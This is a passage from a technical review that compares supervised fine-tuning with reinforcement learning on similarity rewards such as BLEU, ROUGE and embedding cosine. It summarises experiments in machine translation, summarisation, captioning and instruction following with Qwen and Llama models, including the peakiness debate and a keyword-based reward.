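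The disagreement is smaller than it looks. For texts of up to 512 tokens, the classical worst case allows errors several hundred times the baseline, but Arora and colleagues found at most 1.7 times. Beam search and greedy decoding also made GPT-2 repeat itself, and changing the decoding method removed more than half of the extra error without retraining. Like the teachers above, Arora and colleagues' expert model was trained on real text, so its scores for repetitive machine text may be unreliable.

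### Translation outside the training domain

The most relevant old experiment is in Wang and Sennrich's *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). They first trained translation models by maximum likelihood, then continued with minimum risk training, which sampled four candidate translations per sentence and shifted probability towards those with higher BLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation. They trained the German-to-English model only on medical texts and tested it on medical texts and four other domains: IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Two bilingual raters judged how often it hallucinated, meaning that it wrote fluent English unrelated to the source.

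| | Maximum likelihood | Followed by minimum risk |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, medical texts | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| BLEU, other domains | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Hallucinations, other domains | 33% | 26% |

Only about 1% of the original model's translations of medical texts were hallucinations, so there were few for retraining to remove. In one example from the other domains, the original model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", and the retrained model wrote "We have found it".

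Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that the model gave to correct translations and to random sentences from the medical test set. Outside the medical domain, the original model gave the correct translation a higher probability only in the first few words. After that, the two were about equally likely, so the model did not recover once it had started a wrong sentence. After minimum risk training, the model gave the correct translation a higher probability at later positions too. This is close to what a cure for exposure bias should look like, although the model still hallucinated in a quarter of cases. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the retrained model also had extra training, a different objective and poor candidates to learn from.

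### Current models

A newer model's earlier errors can still make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds this in long tasks with many turns. Prompting the model to check itself did not fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent turns in context helped significantly with Gemma 3 12B, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

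It is less clear whether on-policy training is the best remedy. Early results favoured it. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) used the same small model as teacher and student on school maths problems. The teacher had been fine-tuned to 20.5% accuracy, and the student started at 14.4%. Distillation on the student's own texts worked better than distillation on fixed texts, and the student became more accurate than its teacher. Several large developers have since adopted the method, including DeepSeek for V4 and Moonshot AI for Kimi K3.

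Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, suspect that weak SFT baselines explain much of on-policy distillation's reported advantage. They trained several specialist versions of the same starting model, then combined the specialists' skills in one student, using either SFT on the specialists' successful texts or on-policy distillation. They tuned each method separately on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy was nearly identical, but on-policy distillation needed 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours for training. This held even when all the skills were interactive tasks with many turns, where errors can build up the most.

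Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had won. With successful teacher texts and separately tuned learning rates, its lead shrank substantially in all four. In their main experiments, changing the learning rate alone moved SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points, so an untuned SFT baseline could easily make on-policy distillation look better than it is.

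Like RL with a similarity reward, on-policy distillation trains on the model's own prefixes, but it also gives guidance at every token. If it barely beats well-tuned SFT, RL with a single similarity score per text is unlikely to do much better just because it trains on the model's own prefixes.

The limit may not apply to references written by people or by an unrelated model. Xie and colleagues' teacher models came from the same starting model as the student, so their texts were probably close to what the student would write anyway. Other references can be much further away, and the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes SFT as especially vulnerable when its training texts differ sharply from the model's own rollouts. Training on the model's own outputs also helps more when the training targets are good. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), replacing 10% of the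 preference data with the model's own responses raised an instruction-following score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

A similarity reward therefore probably provides only a small part of the claimed cure on prompts like those in training, mainly by making the model's common errors rarer. The benefit could be larger on unfamiliar prompts, where Wang and Sennrich found fewer hallucinations even though BLEU in the training domain had not improved.

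## What did training on BLEU and ROUGE show before 2025?

Wang and Sennrich's translation experiment belongs to a line of work that began in 2015. At that time, developers trained translation, summarisation and captioning models with SFT from randomly initialised weights and evaluated them with BLEU or ROUGE. Several groups tried to train on these metrics directly. Their models were tiny by current standards and mostly wrote single sentences, but they learned from real references and similarity scores.

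### Three ways to train on the metric

Ranzato and colleagues' method, MIXER, switches gradually from SFT to reinforcement learning. It starts with SFT alone, which narrows the model's choice at each position from about 10,000 words to about 50. The model then writes part of the text itself, and REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient method, trains it on that part. That part grows by two or three words every few passes over the training data until it covers the whole text.

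MIXER beat plain SFT on three tasks. Ranzato and colleagues also tested a supervised method, Data as Demonstrator, which sometimes feeds the model its own previous word but keeps the reference's next word as the target:

| Task (metric) | SFT | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German-to-English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
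| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

On translation, the supervised method achieved about four fifths of MIXER's gain without any reward. On headlines, it did worse than SFT, so the reward probably mattered more there. But the headline model trained on ROUGE-2 had a lower BLEU score than the SFT model, 5.80 against 8.16. This version of ROUGE-2 measures only recall, so unlike BLEU, it doesn't penalise extra words.

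*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was very sensitive to its schedule and to other settings, such as the learning rate.

Minimum risk training works with a set of candidates instead of one rollout. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled up to 100 translations of each sentence, added the reference, removed duplicates and rescaled the probabilities within this set $S$:

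$$Q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} \pi_\theta(y'|x)^{\alpha}}$$

Training then raises the average BLEU score under $Q$. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the value they chose, a translation a million times as likely as another gets only 1.07 times the weight. Rare candidates therefore affect the update almost as much as common ones.

Minimum risk training raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points over SFT on five Chinese-to-English test sets. The gains were smaller for English to French (29.88 to 31.30) and English to German (16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the Chinese-English data has four references per sentence instead of one, and the two languages are less closely related. Two people also compared 100 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which model wrote which. One preferred minimum risk training for 54% of the sentences and SFT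 for 22%, and the other preferred them for 53% and 25%. Readers could therefore notice a gain of this size, but the gain may not all have come from the model's own samples, because the candidate set always included the reference, which always had the best score.

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) introduced a baseline that requires no second network. The model writes one caption by always choosing the most probable word, then samples another. The first caption's score is the baseline for the second, so training makes a sampled caption more probable only if it scores higher than the first. The main reward was CIDEr, a metric that compares the n-grams of a caption with those of several references. Training raised CIDEr from 90.9 after SFT to 106.3, compared with 104.9 for MIXER.

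Rennie and colleagues then changed only the metric used as the reward. The table gives the change in each score compared with SFT:

| Reward | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each reward produced the best score on its own metric. Training on CIDEr improved all four metrics, while training on METEOR made the other three worse than after SFT. The references and the type of model were the same throughout, so these differences mostly reflect the scorer. This is evidence against the sceptic's claim that the scorer adds nothing to the references, although what it adds can be harmful.

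### When better scores did not mean better text

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports the most thorough test in a large system. The team first trained its models with SFT until they stopped improving, then trained them on a weighted sum of the SFT objective and the expected similarity to the reference, using the average score of 15 sampled translations as the baseline. They measured similarity with GLEU, a relative of BLEU designed for single sentences. GLEU computes the share of the translation's n-grams that match the reference and the share of the reference's n-grams that match the translation, and takes the smaller of the two.

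From English to French, with 36 million sentence pairs, BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92. From English to German, it went from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development set. Wu and colleagues then combined eight English-to-French models of each kind and asked people to rate 500 translations on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Translations | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
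| Neural models, SFT only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural models, SFT and reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The gain of 0.81 BLEU did not show in the raters' scores. Wu and colleagues say the sample may have been too small, the gain may have been too small for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value. Because of this doubt, they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

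Their development results also suggest that a better decoder could provide part of what reinforcement learning taught the model. With beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps the most probable, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0. When the decoder also corrected for length and for untranslated parts of the source, the gain fell by about half, with best scores of 31.4 without reinforcement learning and 32.2 with it.

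In summarisation, optimising ROUGE could make the text clearly less readable. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared SFT, reinforcement learning and a mixture of the two. People rated summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 10 for relevance and readability. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but its summaries were rated the least readable and often ended with short, cut-off sentences. ROUGE counts matching words and doesn't measure whether a sentence is complete. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left that model's scores out of its comparison because the summaries were hard to read.

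The model trained on both objectives had a higher ROUGE score than the SFT model and the best human ratings for relevance and readability. References rarely stop in mid-sentence, so the SFT part of the objective probably discouraged the model from doing so. The reward was therefore useful when added to imitation, though it was a poor replacement for it.

### Smaller gains from stronger starting models

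Many of the early gains were made on weak starting models. Shen and colleagues' SFT model for Chinese to English reached its best BLEU score after about 20 hours of training and then got much worse, which suggests it was overfitting. Better regularisation might have produced a stronger baseline.

In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) put more work into the SFT baseline by using label smoothing, which reserves a little probability for every word other than the reference word to keep the model from becoming too certain. They then applied a version of minimum risk training, usually with 16 candidates per sentence. They left the reference out of the candidate set because including it could destabilise training, with the model learning to give almost every text a low probability as long as the reference's was slightly higher.

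On German to English, the gain over the strong model was 0.61 BLEU, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 over five runs. Edunov and colleagues also rebuilt a weaker model from earlier work, and there the gain was 2.75. The table adds MIXER's result on similar data, although differences in preparation mean that its scores are not strictly comparable:

| Starting model | SFT | After training on BLEU | Gain |
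|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues, German to English | 17.74 | 20.73 | 2.99 |
| Edunov and colleagues, German to English, weaker model | 23.93 | 26.68 | 2.75 |
| Edunov and colleagues, German to English, strong model | 32.23 | 32.84 | 0.61 |
| Edunov and colleagues, English to French | 40.58 | 40.95 | 0.37 |
| Edunov and colleagues, English to French, with self-attention | 41.02 | 41.22 | 0.20 |

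Even the gain of 0.61 depended partly on continued SFT. In a comparison with five candidates per sentence, minimum risk training alone raised BLEU from 32.21 to 32.45, while combining it with the SFT loss raised it to 32.85. The gain was also about half as large when the starting model had been trained without label smoothing. Edunov and colleagues attribute this to the flatter distribution that label smoothing produces, which later training can improve more.

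They also tested whether the candidates had to come from the current model. BLEU reached 32.44 with candidates generated once before training, and 32.85 with new candidates generated at every step, though training then ran at one twenty-sixth of the speed. Using the current model's candidates therefore accounted for nearly two thirds of the small overall gain.

A simpler loss picks the candidate with the highest BLEU score and raises its probability relative to the others. Combined with the SFT loss, it reached 32.68 BLEU, about three quarters of the gain from minimum risk training. Most of the gain therefore required only picking the best candidate, not averaging over every candidate's score.

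### The experiment with a constant reward

Choshen and colleagues questioned whether the reward caused these small gains. They trained a Transformer to translate from German to English, then continued training it with REINFORCE on data from the same collection. With expected BLEU as the reward, the score on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for everything the model wrote, the score rose to 30.72.

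A constant reward contains no information about the reference. If it works as well as BLEU, then the improvement doesn't depend on the reference, and this stage of training isn't even a noisy form of imitation.

A constant reward changes the model even though its expected update is zero, because the model rarely sees exactly the same context more than a few times during training. Suppose the model chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without a baseline, a constant reward raises the probability of whichever word the model samples. Sampling the likelier word raises its logit by 0.1, in units of the learning rate, and sampling the rarer word lowers the likelier word's logit by 0.9. These changes cancel out on average, but in five samples there is a 59% chance that the rarer word never appears, and then the likelier word's logit only rises.

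Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, because probability gathers at the peak of the distribution. They measured it by entropy, which is lower when probability is more concentrated. In simulations using a real translation model's output probabilities, a single step with a constant reward lowered average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. In the full translation experiment with BLEU as the reward, it fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

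They also argued that reinforcement learning could hardly promote words the model ranked low. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, they gave the best token a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens a reward of 1, and all others 0. The best token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely rose even after a million steps. Minimum risk training had similar trouble with tokens that started in third place or lower, but it made the distribution only slightly peakier.

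The translation model's results were consistent with this. Before reinforcement learning, the model ranked the reference token first in about two thirds of contexts and fourth or lower in about half of the rest. Afterwards, it ranked more reference tokens first and fewer second, with little consistent change at lower ranks. The run with the constant reward showed a similar pattern.

Peakiness can't fully explain the better translations, though. If the model always writes its most probable word, making that word more probable doesn't change the translation. BLEU can improve only if a different word becomes the most probable, or if the model uses beam search, which compares the probabilities of whole texts. A constant reward can change the order of words that start with similar probabilities, but it doesn't systematically favour the better ones.

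Choshen and colleagues also proved that minimum risk training doesn't maximise the expected reward, even in principle. In their example with one parameter, the best setting is 0.25, but minimum risk training settles at about 0.295. This lowers the expected reward only slightly, from about 0.563 to 0.561. The proof matters more for the method's theoretical justification than for its results.

### The reply

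In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) suspected that the original experiment had left the model too little to learn. They trained one German-to-English Transformer on transcripts of talks and another on a general translation collection. They then trained both further on the talks, which were a new domain only for the second model, with BLEU as the reward. They repeated each reinforcement learning run three times.

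The table gives BLEU on the talks with a beam of five, and the relative increase in the average probability of the model's most probable token, which measures peakiness:

| Further training | BLEU, familiar data | Peakiness | BLEU, new domain | Peakiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | – | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | +1% | 20.35 | +115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | +25% | 22.62 | +89% |
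| BLEU reward with a baseline | 34.40 | +28% | 24.53 | +95% |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | +33% | 27.08 | +104% |
| SFT on the references | – | – | 29.38 | +25% |

In the new domain, the constant reward made the model peakier than any other method did, but didn't improve BLEU. Translations got worse during training at the usual learning rate, and a lower rate brought an average gain of only 0.09. SFT improved BLEU the most and increased peakiness the least. So a peakier distribution is neither sufficient nor necessary for a large gain.

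Peakiness and BLEU scores tended to rise together among the runs with a BLEU reward. To separate them, Kiegeland and Kreutzer changed the temperature at which the model sampled its rollouts. On familiar data, a temperature of 0.8 increased peakiness by 30% and a temperature of 1.2 by 17%. Yet when the models always chose the most probable word, their BLEU scores were almost equal, at 33.80 and 33.88. In the new domain, the lower temperature gave a higher BLEU score, 23.82 against 21.58. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute this to the model's unfamiliarity with the data, which makes its less likely samples poor material to learn from.

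They also found that low-ranked words could rise in rank. A higher sampling temperature moved more reference tokens out of the lowest rank they counted. So did a baseline, because it lets training make poor samples less likely. This answers only part of the objection, because Choshen and colleagues had accepted that reinforcement learning might move some words from very low ranks to moderately low ones, but argued that such words would still be too improbable to appear in a translation.

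The two papers also disagree about baselines. Choshen and colleagues reported that their model stopped learning when they subtracted a baseline that brought the expected reward to zero, and took this as a sign that the reward wasn't responsible for the gains. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, a baseline nearly doubled the gain in the new domain, from 2.27 to 4.18 BLEU, which is what theory predicts if the reward is informative.

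The results are closer on familiar data. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's largest gain there was about half a BLEU point, and they suggest that a model has little left to learn from rewards on data it was already trained on. This may be why an informative reward helped so little in Choshen and colleagues' experiments. It doesn't explain why a constant reward raised BLEU by 0.41 in one paper and 0.01 in the other. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

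The reply shows convincingly that a model can learn something from a similarity reward. The original experiment still matters for small gains, because an improvement of half a BLEU point is little evidence about the scorer unless training with a constant reward doesn't produce the same improvement.

### Scores instead of references

Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiment in the new domain also comes close to testing the sceptic's view directly. SFT trained on the references, while reinforcement learning received only BLEU scores computed from them. SFT gained 9.0 points, minimum risk training gained 6.7, about three quarters as much, and the best single-sample policy gradient method gained 4.5. The scores therefore conveyed much of what a model could learn from the references, but less than the references themselves did.

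Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU to simulate people who rate translations but don't write any. They weren't trying to beat SFT, which has no references to train on in that situation. They also didn't try reinforcement learning after SFT in the new domain, but their result on the familiar data, the talks, gives some idea of what to expect. That model had already trained on the talks with SFT, and minimum risk training added 0.56 points.

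Training on BLEU and ROUGE required a competent starting model. Kiegeland and Kreutzer note that all their reinforcement learning methods would fail from a random start, because no sampled translation would earn any reward.

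## Which method does better when both use the same references?

Three papers since 2025 compare the two methods on ordinary instruction-following prompts, using large pretrained models instead of the small translation models of earlier work. Two report that a similarity reward matches or beats SFT. The third reports that a BLEU reward does worse than SFT, on two of the same starting models.

Chang and colleagues trained with both methods for one pass over 5,000 prompts, each with one reference. GPT-4.1-mini graded the models' answers on four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from each of two collections, TULU and INFINITY, and used embedding cosine as the reward. They also tried SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the same references. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, trained on 10,000 prompts with references written by GPT-4o-mini.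 They compared SFT with reinforcement learning using either BLEU or a reward of their own design, and averaged the results of five benchmarks.

All the starting models come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family or Meta's Llama 3.1 family, both from 2024. The table's figures for Wang and colleagues are AlpacaEval win rates with their smaller encoder. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges each answer against one from a fixed rival model, and the benchmark corrects the win rate for the judge's preference for long answers. The rows use different scales, so only numbers within the same row are comparable.

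| Study and reward | Starting model | Before | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, BLEU | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | – | 35.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | – | 25.8 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues, cosine, TULU | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 4.08 | 8.61 | 10.82 | – |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.98 | 8.28 | 16.43 | 15.72 | – |
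| | Qwen2.5-32B | 5.97 | 14.09 | 19.11 | 19.43 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, cosine, INFINITY | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 14.92 | 11.17 | 24.70 | – |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.98 | 21.01 | 26.34 | 30.73 | – |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 5.97 | 37.10 | 35.94 | 45.28 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, BLEU | Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 26.7 | 23.8 | – | 11.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 36.3 | 31.6 | – | 12.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 43.1 | 39.4 | – | 12.7 |
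| Jiang and colleagues, own reward | Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 26.7 | 31.1 | – | 11.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 36.3 | 39.8 | – | 12.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 43.1 | 46.3 | – | 12.7 |

Reinforcement learning beats SFT in six of the first nine rows, but in none of the three where Jiang and colleagues used BLEU.

The random-reward column shows that the gains from BLEU are not a side effect of running GRPO. Choshen and colleagues raised a similar doubt about translation, where a constant reward worked as well as BLEU. Under GRPO a constant reward produces no update, so the nearest equivalent is a random number between 0 and 1, which moves the model only by noise. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, this random reward raised the Qwen models' scores by at most 1.4 points and lowered the 3B model's score by 4.3. It severely damaged the performance of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already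 followed instructions well.

### More passes for SFT

A single pass over 5,000 prompts means something different for each method. Chang and colleagues used batches of 32 for both, but a GRPO batch holds eight rollouts for each of only four prompts. One pass therefore took 1,250 steps with GRPO and about 157 with SFT. In an appendix, they also trained SFT for 1,250 steps, or about eight passes:

| Starting model | SFT, one pass | SFT, 1,250 steps | BLEU reward, 1,250 steps |
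|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 |

Both wins for BLEU turn into losses. Chang and colleagues still call BLEU largely competitive, which is fair for the 7B model, but on the 3B model BLEU trails by 3.9 points, more than twice its earlier lead. On Llama, extra passes made SFT slightly worse. With the better number of passes for each model, SFT is ahead on all three, though choosing that number after seeing the benchmark scores slightly favors SFT. GRPO also needed more computation for the same number of steps, because it had to generate 40,000 rollouts to train on.

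Jiang and colleagues gave SFT three passes. With several passes, SFT beats BLEU on both Qwen models in both papers, by 1.2 to 4.7 points, which resolves much of the conflict between the papers.

Results from translation fit this pattern. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) continued training from SFT checkpoints. GRPO, rewarded either by BLEU and a similar character-matching measure or by learned quality scores, added about 1.3 BLEU and then stagnated, while further SFT added about 6. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) gave GRPO a reward that needs no reference, so it compares the methods at similar computation but not with the same references. Their results were close, and after three passes SFT led in Swahili, Turkish, Japanese, Yoruba and both variants of Chinese. But the lead depended on the metric. In Yoruba, SFT lowered a learned quality score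 by 0.022, while GRPO raised it by 0.004.

### Prompts that suit the reward

Chang and colleagues chose their 5,000 prompts by running the starting model on 50,000 and keeping those on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The choice of prompts made a large difference in a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts and Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the hardest prompts gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts, 38.8 for prompts of medium difficulty and 33.4 for the easiest, which was slightly below the untrained model.

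So the choice of prompts made a 4.6-point difference for BLEU, the same as BLEU's lead over one pass of SFT. SFT used the same hard prompts, but nobody checked whether those are the best prompts for SFT, and they may well not be. A base model often gets a very low BLEU score because it hasn't answered the question; in one published example, Qwen responded to a request for headlines with Python code and some Korean. On prompts like that, almost any sensible answer scores higher than the rest of its group, so BLEU gives a clear signal. Jiang and colleagues drew their prompts at random, which may have reduced BLEU's advantage.

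### Where the embedding reward wins

Wang and colleagues trained SFT with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on every model. For reinforcement learning they tuned the rate and chose 10⁻⁶ for Llama and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for Qwen. They also ran the two methods in different software, because the SFT module of the package they used for reinforcement learning produced repetitive answers. Only reinforcement learning had a penalty against repetition, which gave a rollout −1 if its longest repeated passage exceeded both 100 characters and a tenth of the reference's length. They describe training as stable without this penalty.

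One result suggests that the SFT baseline was weak. On TULU, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 8.98 to 8.28. Reinforcement learning's largest lead in the table is in the same row. In work on distillation, Xie and colleagues moved SFT's score by up to 11.3 points by changing only the learning rate, and none of the leads here is that large.

The win rates also depend on the length correction. On TULU, the Llama model trained on similarity wrote answers about half as long as the SFT model's. For Qwen2.5-32B, the uncorrected win rate was 10.33 with the similarity reward and 10.85 with SFT, so the similarity reward leads by five points only after the correction.

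A benchmark without a judge gives a different winner. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a required format or a word that must not appear. On TULU, SFT beat the similarity reward on all three models:

| Starting model | Before | SFT | Similarity reward | SFT, then similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.99 | 58.39 | 20.62 | 62.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.97 | 56.71 | 53.60 | 66.67 |
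| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.16 | 68.23 | 60.31 | 75.54 |

On AlpacaEval, the similarity reward won all three comparisons. The cosine between two embeddings probably changes very little when an answer breaks a word limit or a formatting rule, so the reward does little to train the model to follow such instructions. On INFINITY, SFT beat the similarity reward on IFEval only with Llama.

Wang and colleagues also report that, with the smaller encoder, reinforcement learning beat SFT on 9 to 16 of 18 standard benchmarks, depending on the model and collection. In many of these wins, SFT had lowered the model's score. With Llama on TULU, reinforcement learning scored strictly higher on 11 benchmarks, and on eight of those SFT scored below the untrained model. On four of those eight, reinforcement learning also lowered the score slightly, but by less than SFT did.

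The scorer's effect on the results is harder to explain if reinforcement learning on similarity is only noisy imitation. On INFINITY, with the same references and prompts, replacing the small encoder with the large one raised Qwen2.5-32B's win rate from 35.94 to 42.21 and turned a narrow loss to SFT into a clear win. For Llama, however, the larger encoder was slightly worse on both collections. In Chang and colleagues' smaller experiment, BERTScore with five references reached 44.2, close to BLEU's 45.3 with one, while a combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L reached only 41.6.

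Wang and colleagues also found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the same references beat SFT alone on AlpacaEval for every model, collection and encoder. The largest gain was from 14.92 to 30.51, with Llama and the larger encoder. But they did not try a second stage of SFT, so some of the gain may come from longer training. With Qwen, however, Chang and colleagues found that GRPO on BLEU worked worse after SFT than directly on the base model.

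### What the BLEU-trained models write

Chang and colleagues found that the two kinds of model differ in their outputs as well as their scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the BLEU-trained model's answers were less repetitive and shorter, averaging 686 tokens compared with 947 for the SFT model. The BLEU-trained model also used Markdown formatting more often, in 71% of its answers compared with 48%.

BLEU training also led the Qwen models to begin many answers with "Certainly!", a habit the untrained models did not have. The 7B model began 27% of its answers this way and the 3B model 52%, compared with fewer than 1% of the references. Llama models did not do this. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a slight tendency from Qwen's pretraining. One extra word hardly affects the BLEU score of a long answer, so the reward would do little to stop it. SFT raises the probability of the references' own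 first words, so it has no comparable way to spread an opening they lack.

On the creative tasks in one benchmark, the 7B model scored 66.7 after training on BLEU and 60.4 after SFT, while Llama's two scores were almost equal. These results show no sign that the consensus effect described earlier made creative writing duller.

On factual accuracy, BLEU did surprisingly well for a formula that ranked a false sentence about yeast above two true ones. Chang and colleagues used an automatic tool that splits an answer into claims and looks for support for each on the web. Its main score combines the share of supported claims with whether the answer makes enough of them:

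| Questions | SFT | BLEU reward | Supported claims, SFT | Supported claims, BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.5 | 57.2% | 63.9% |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 89.0 | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 54.2 | 48.4% | 49.4% |

The models differ much less in accuracy alone than in the combined score, because the SFT model often made too few claims. These figures probably come from the SFT model with one pass, and Chang and colleagues give none for the longer run. The tool also makes mistakes, such as accepting the claim that Kane Tanaka, who died in 2022, was the world's oldest living person. Jiang and colleagues print an example that favors SFT instead. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, their SFT model correctly answered that it had become Meta, while their BLEU-trained model wrote a long and false denial.

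None of the three papers includes a human comparison of a similarity-trained model with an SFT model. Chang and colleagues ran a human evaluation, but it compared their BLEU-trained model with one trained using a reward model. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases, and their agreement with each other was only fair.

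The comparison with SFT therefore rests largely on language models as judges, which may respond to formatting as much as to content. This bias could also favour SFT in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, where GPT-4o-mini wrote the references and GPT-4.1-mini, from the same company, judged the answers. Closely copying the references' style may have raised an answer's score. But SFT still beat BLEU for all three of their models on IFEval, which is scored without a judge.

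### A reward with help from another model

Jiang and colleagues' own reward keeps only those parts of the reference that a language model considers important. GPT-4o-mini first reads the prompt and lists the key points that an answer should cover. For each key point, it then picks keywords of one or two words from the reference, about 15% of the text in all. During training, a program finds these keywords in the rollout and compares their order with their order in the reference:

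$$r_{content} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{LCS}(K^m_{ref}, K^m_{rollout})}{\max\big(|K^m_{ref}|, |K^m_{rollout}|\big)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of key points, $K^m$ is the sequence of keywords found for key point $m$, with repetitions, and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. With three references per prompt, the score for each key point uses the best match among them. For the other half of the reward, which covers style, GPT-4o-mini writes a few short Python checks for features of the reference such as length, headings and lists, and gives each check a weight. The total reward is the average of the two halves.

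For the bread reference, "Yeast turns sugar into gas, and the gas lifts the dough", suppose the keywords are "yeast", "sugar" and "gas" for where the gas comes from, and "gas", "lifts" and "dough" for what it does. Rollout A, "Yeast turns sugar into gas that lifts the dough", scores 0.75 because it mentions gas once instead of twice. Rollout C, which contains the false claim that gas is turned into sugar, scores 0.88. Rollout B, about fermentation and carbon dioxide, scores zero unless another reference uses its words. So on this short example the reward makes the same mistakes as BLEU. It should do better on long answers, where most n-grams have nothing to do with the content.

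This reward beat SFT on all three starting models, by 3.2 to 4.4 points. However, it contains information that SFT didn't receive, namely GPT-4o-mini's judgment about which words matter. An ablation on Qwen2.5-3B shows how much this contributes:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| No style checks | 28.3 |
| Keywords chosen by a word-frequency formula | 27.4 |
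| Keywords chosen at random | 27.0 |
| No keywords, style checks only | 18.1 |
| Keywords counted regardless of order | 17.8 |
| SFT, for comparison | 26.7 |

With random keywords, the lead over SFT shrank from 4.4 points to 0.3, so nearly all of the lead depended on the language model's choice of keywords. When the reward ignored the order of the keywords, the model being trained learned to write extremely long answers that contained as many of them as possible.

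SFT might use the same information if it gave the important words more weight. *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) attributes SFT's worse performance in a similar comparison to its equal weighting of tokens. It trains a model to rewrite sentences so that a translation system handles them better, and compares reinforcement learning with SFT on rewrites selected by the same reward. Most good rewrites change only a few words, so an SFT model gets nearly every token right by copying the original sentence, whereas reinforcement learning gives no reward for a copy.

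Jiang and colleagues also claim that their reward substantially outperforms SFT trained on ten times as much data. With 100,000 prompts, SFT reached 30.5 on the 3B model and 38.5 on the 7B model, so their reward led by 0.6 and 1.3 points. These scores are averages of three runs, and they don't indicate how much the runs varied. On AlpacaEval, the 3B model did better with SFT on the larger set, 25.1 to 23.7. "Substantially" is too strong, but matching SFT with a tenth of the prompts is still useful where prompts and references are scarce.

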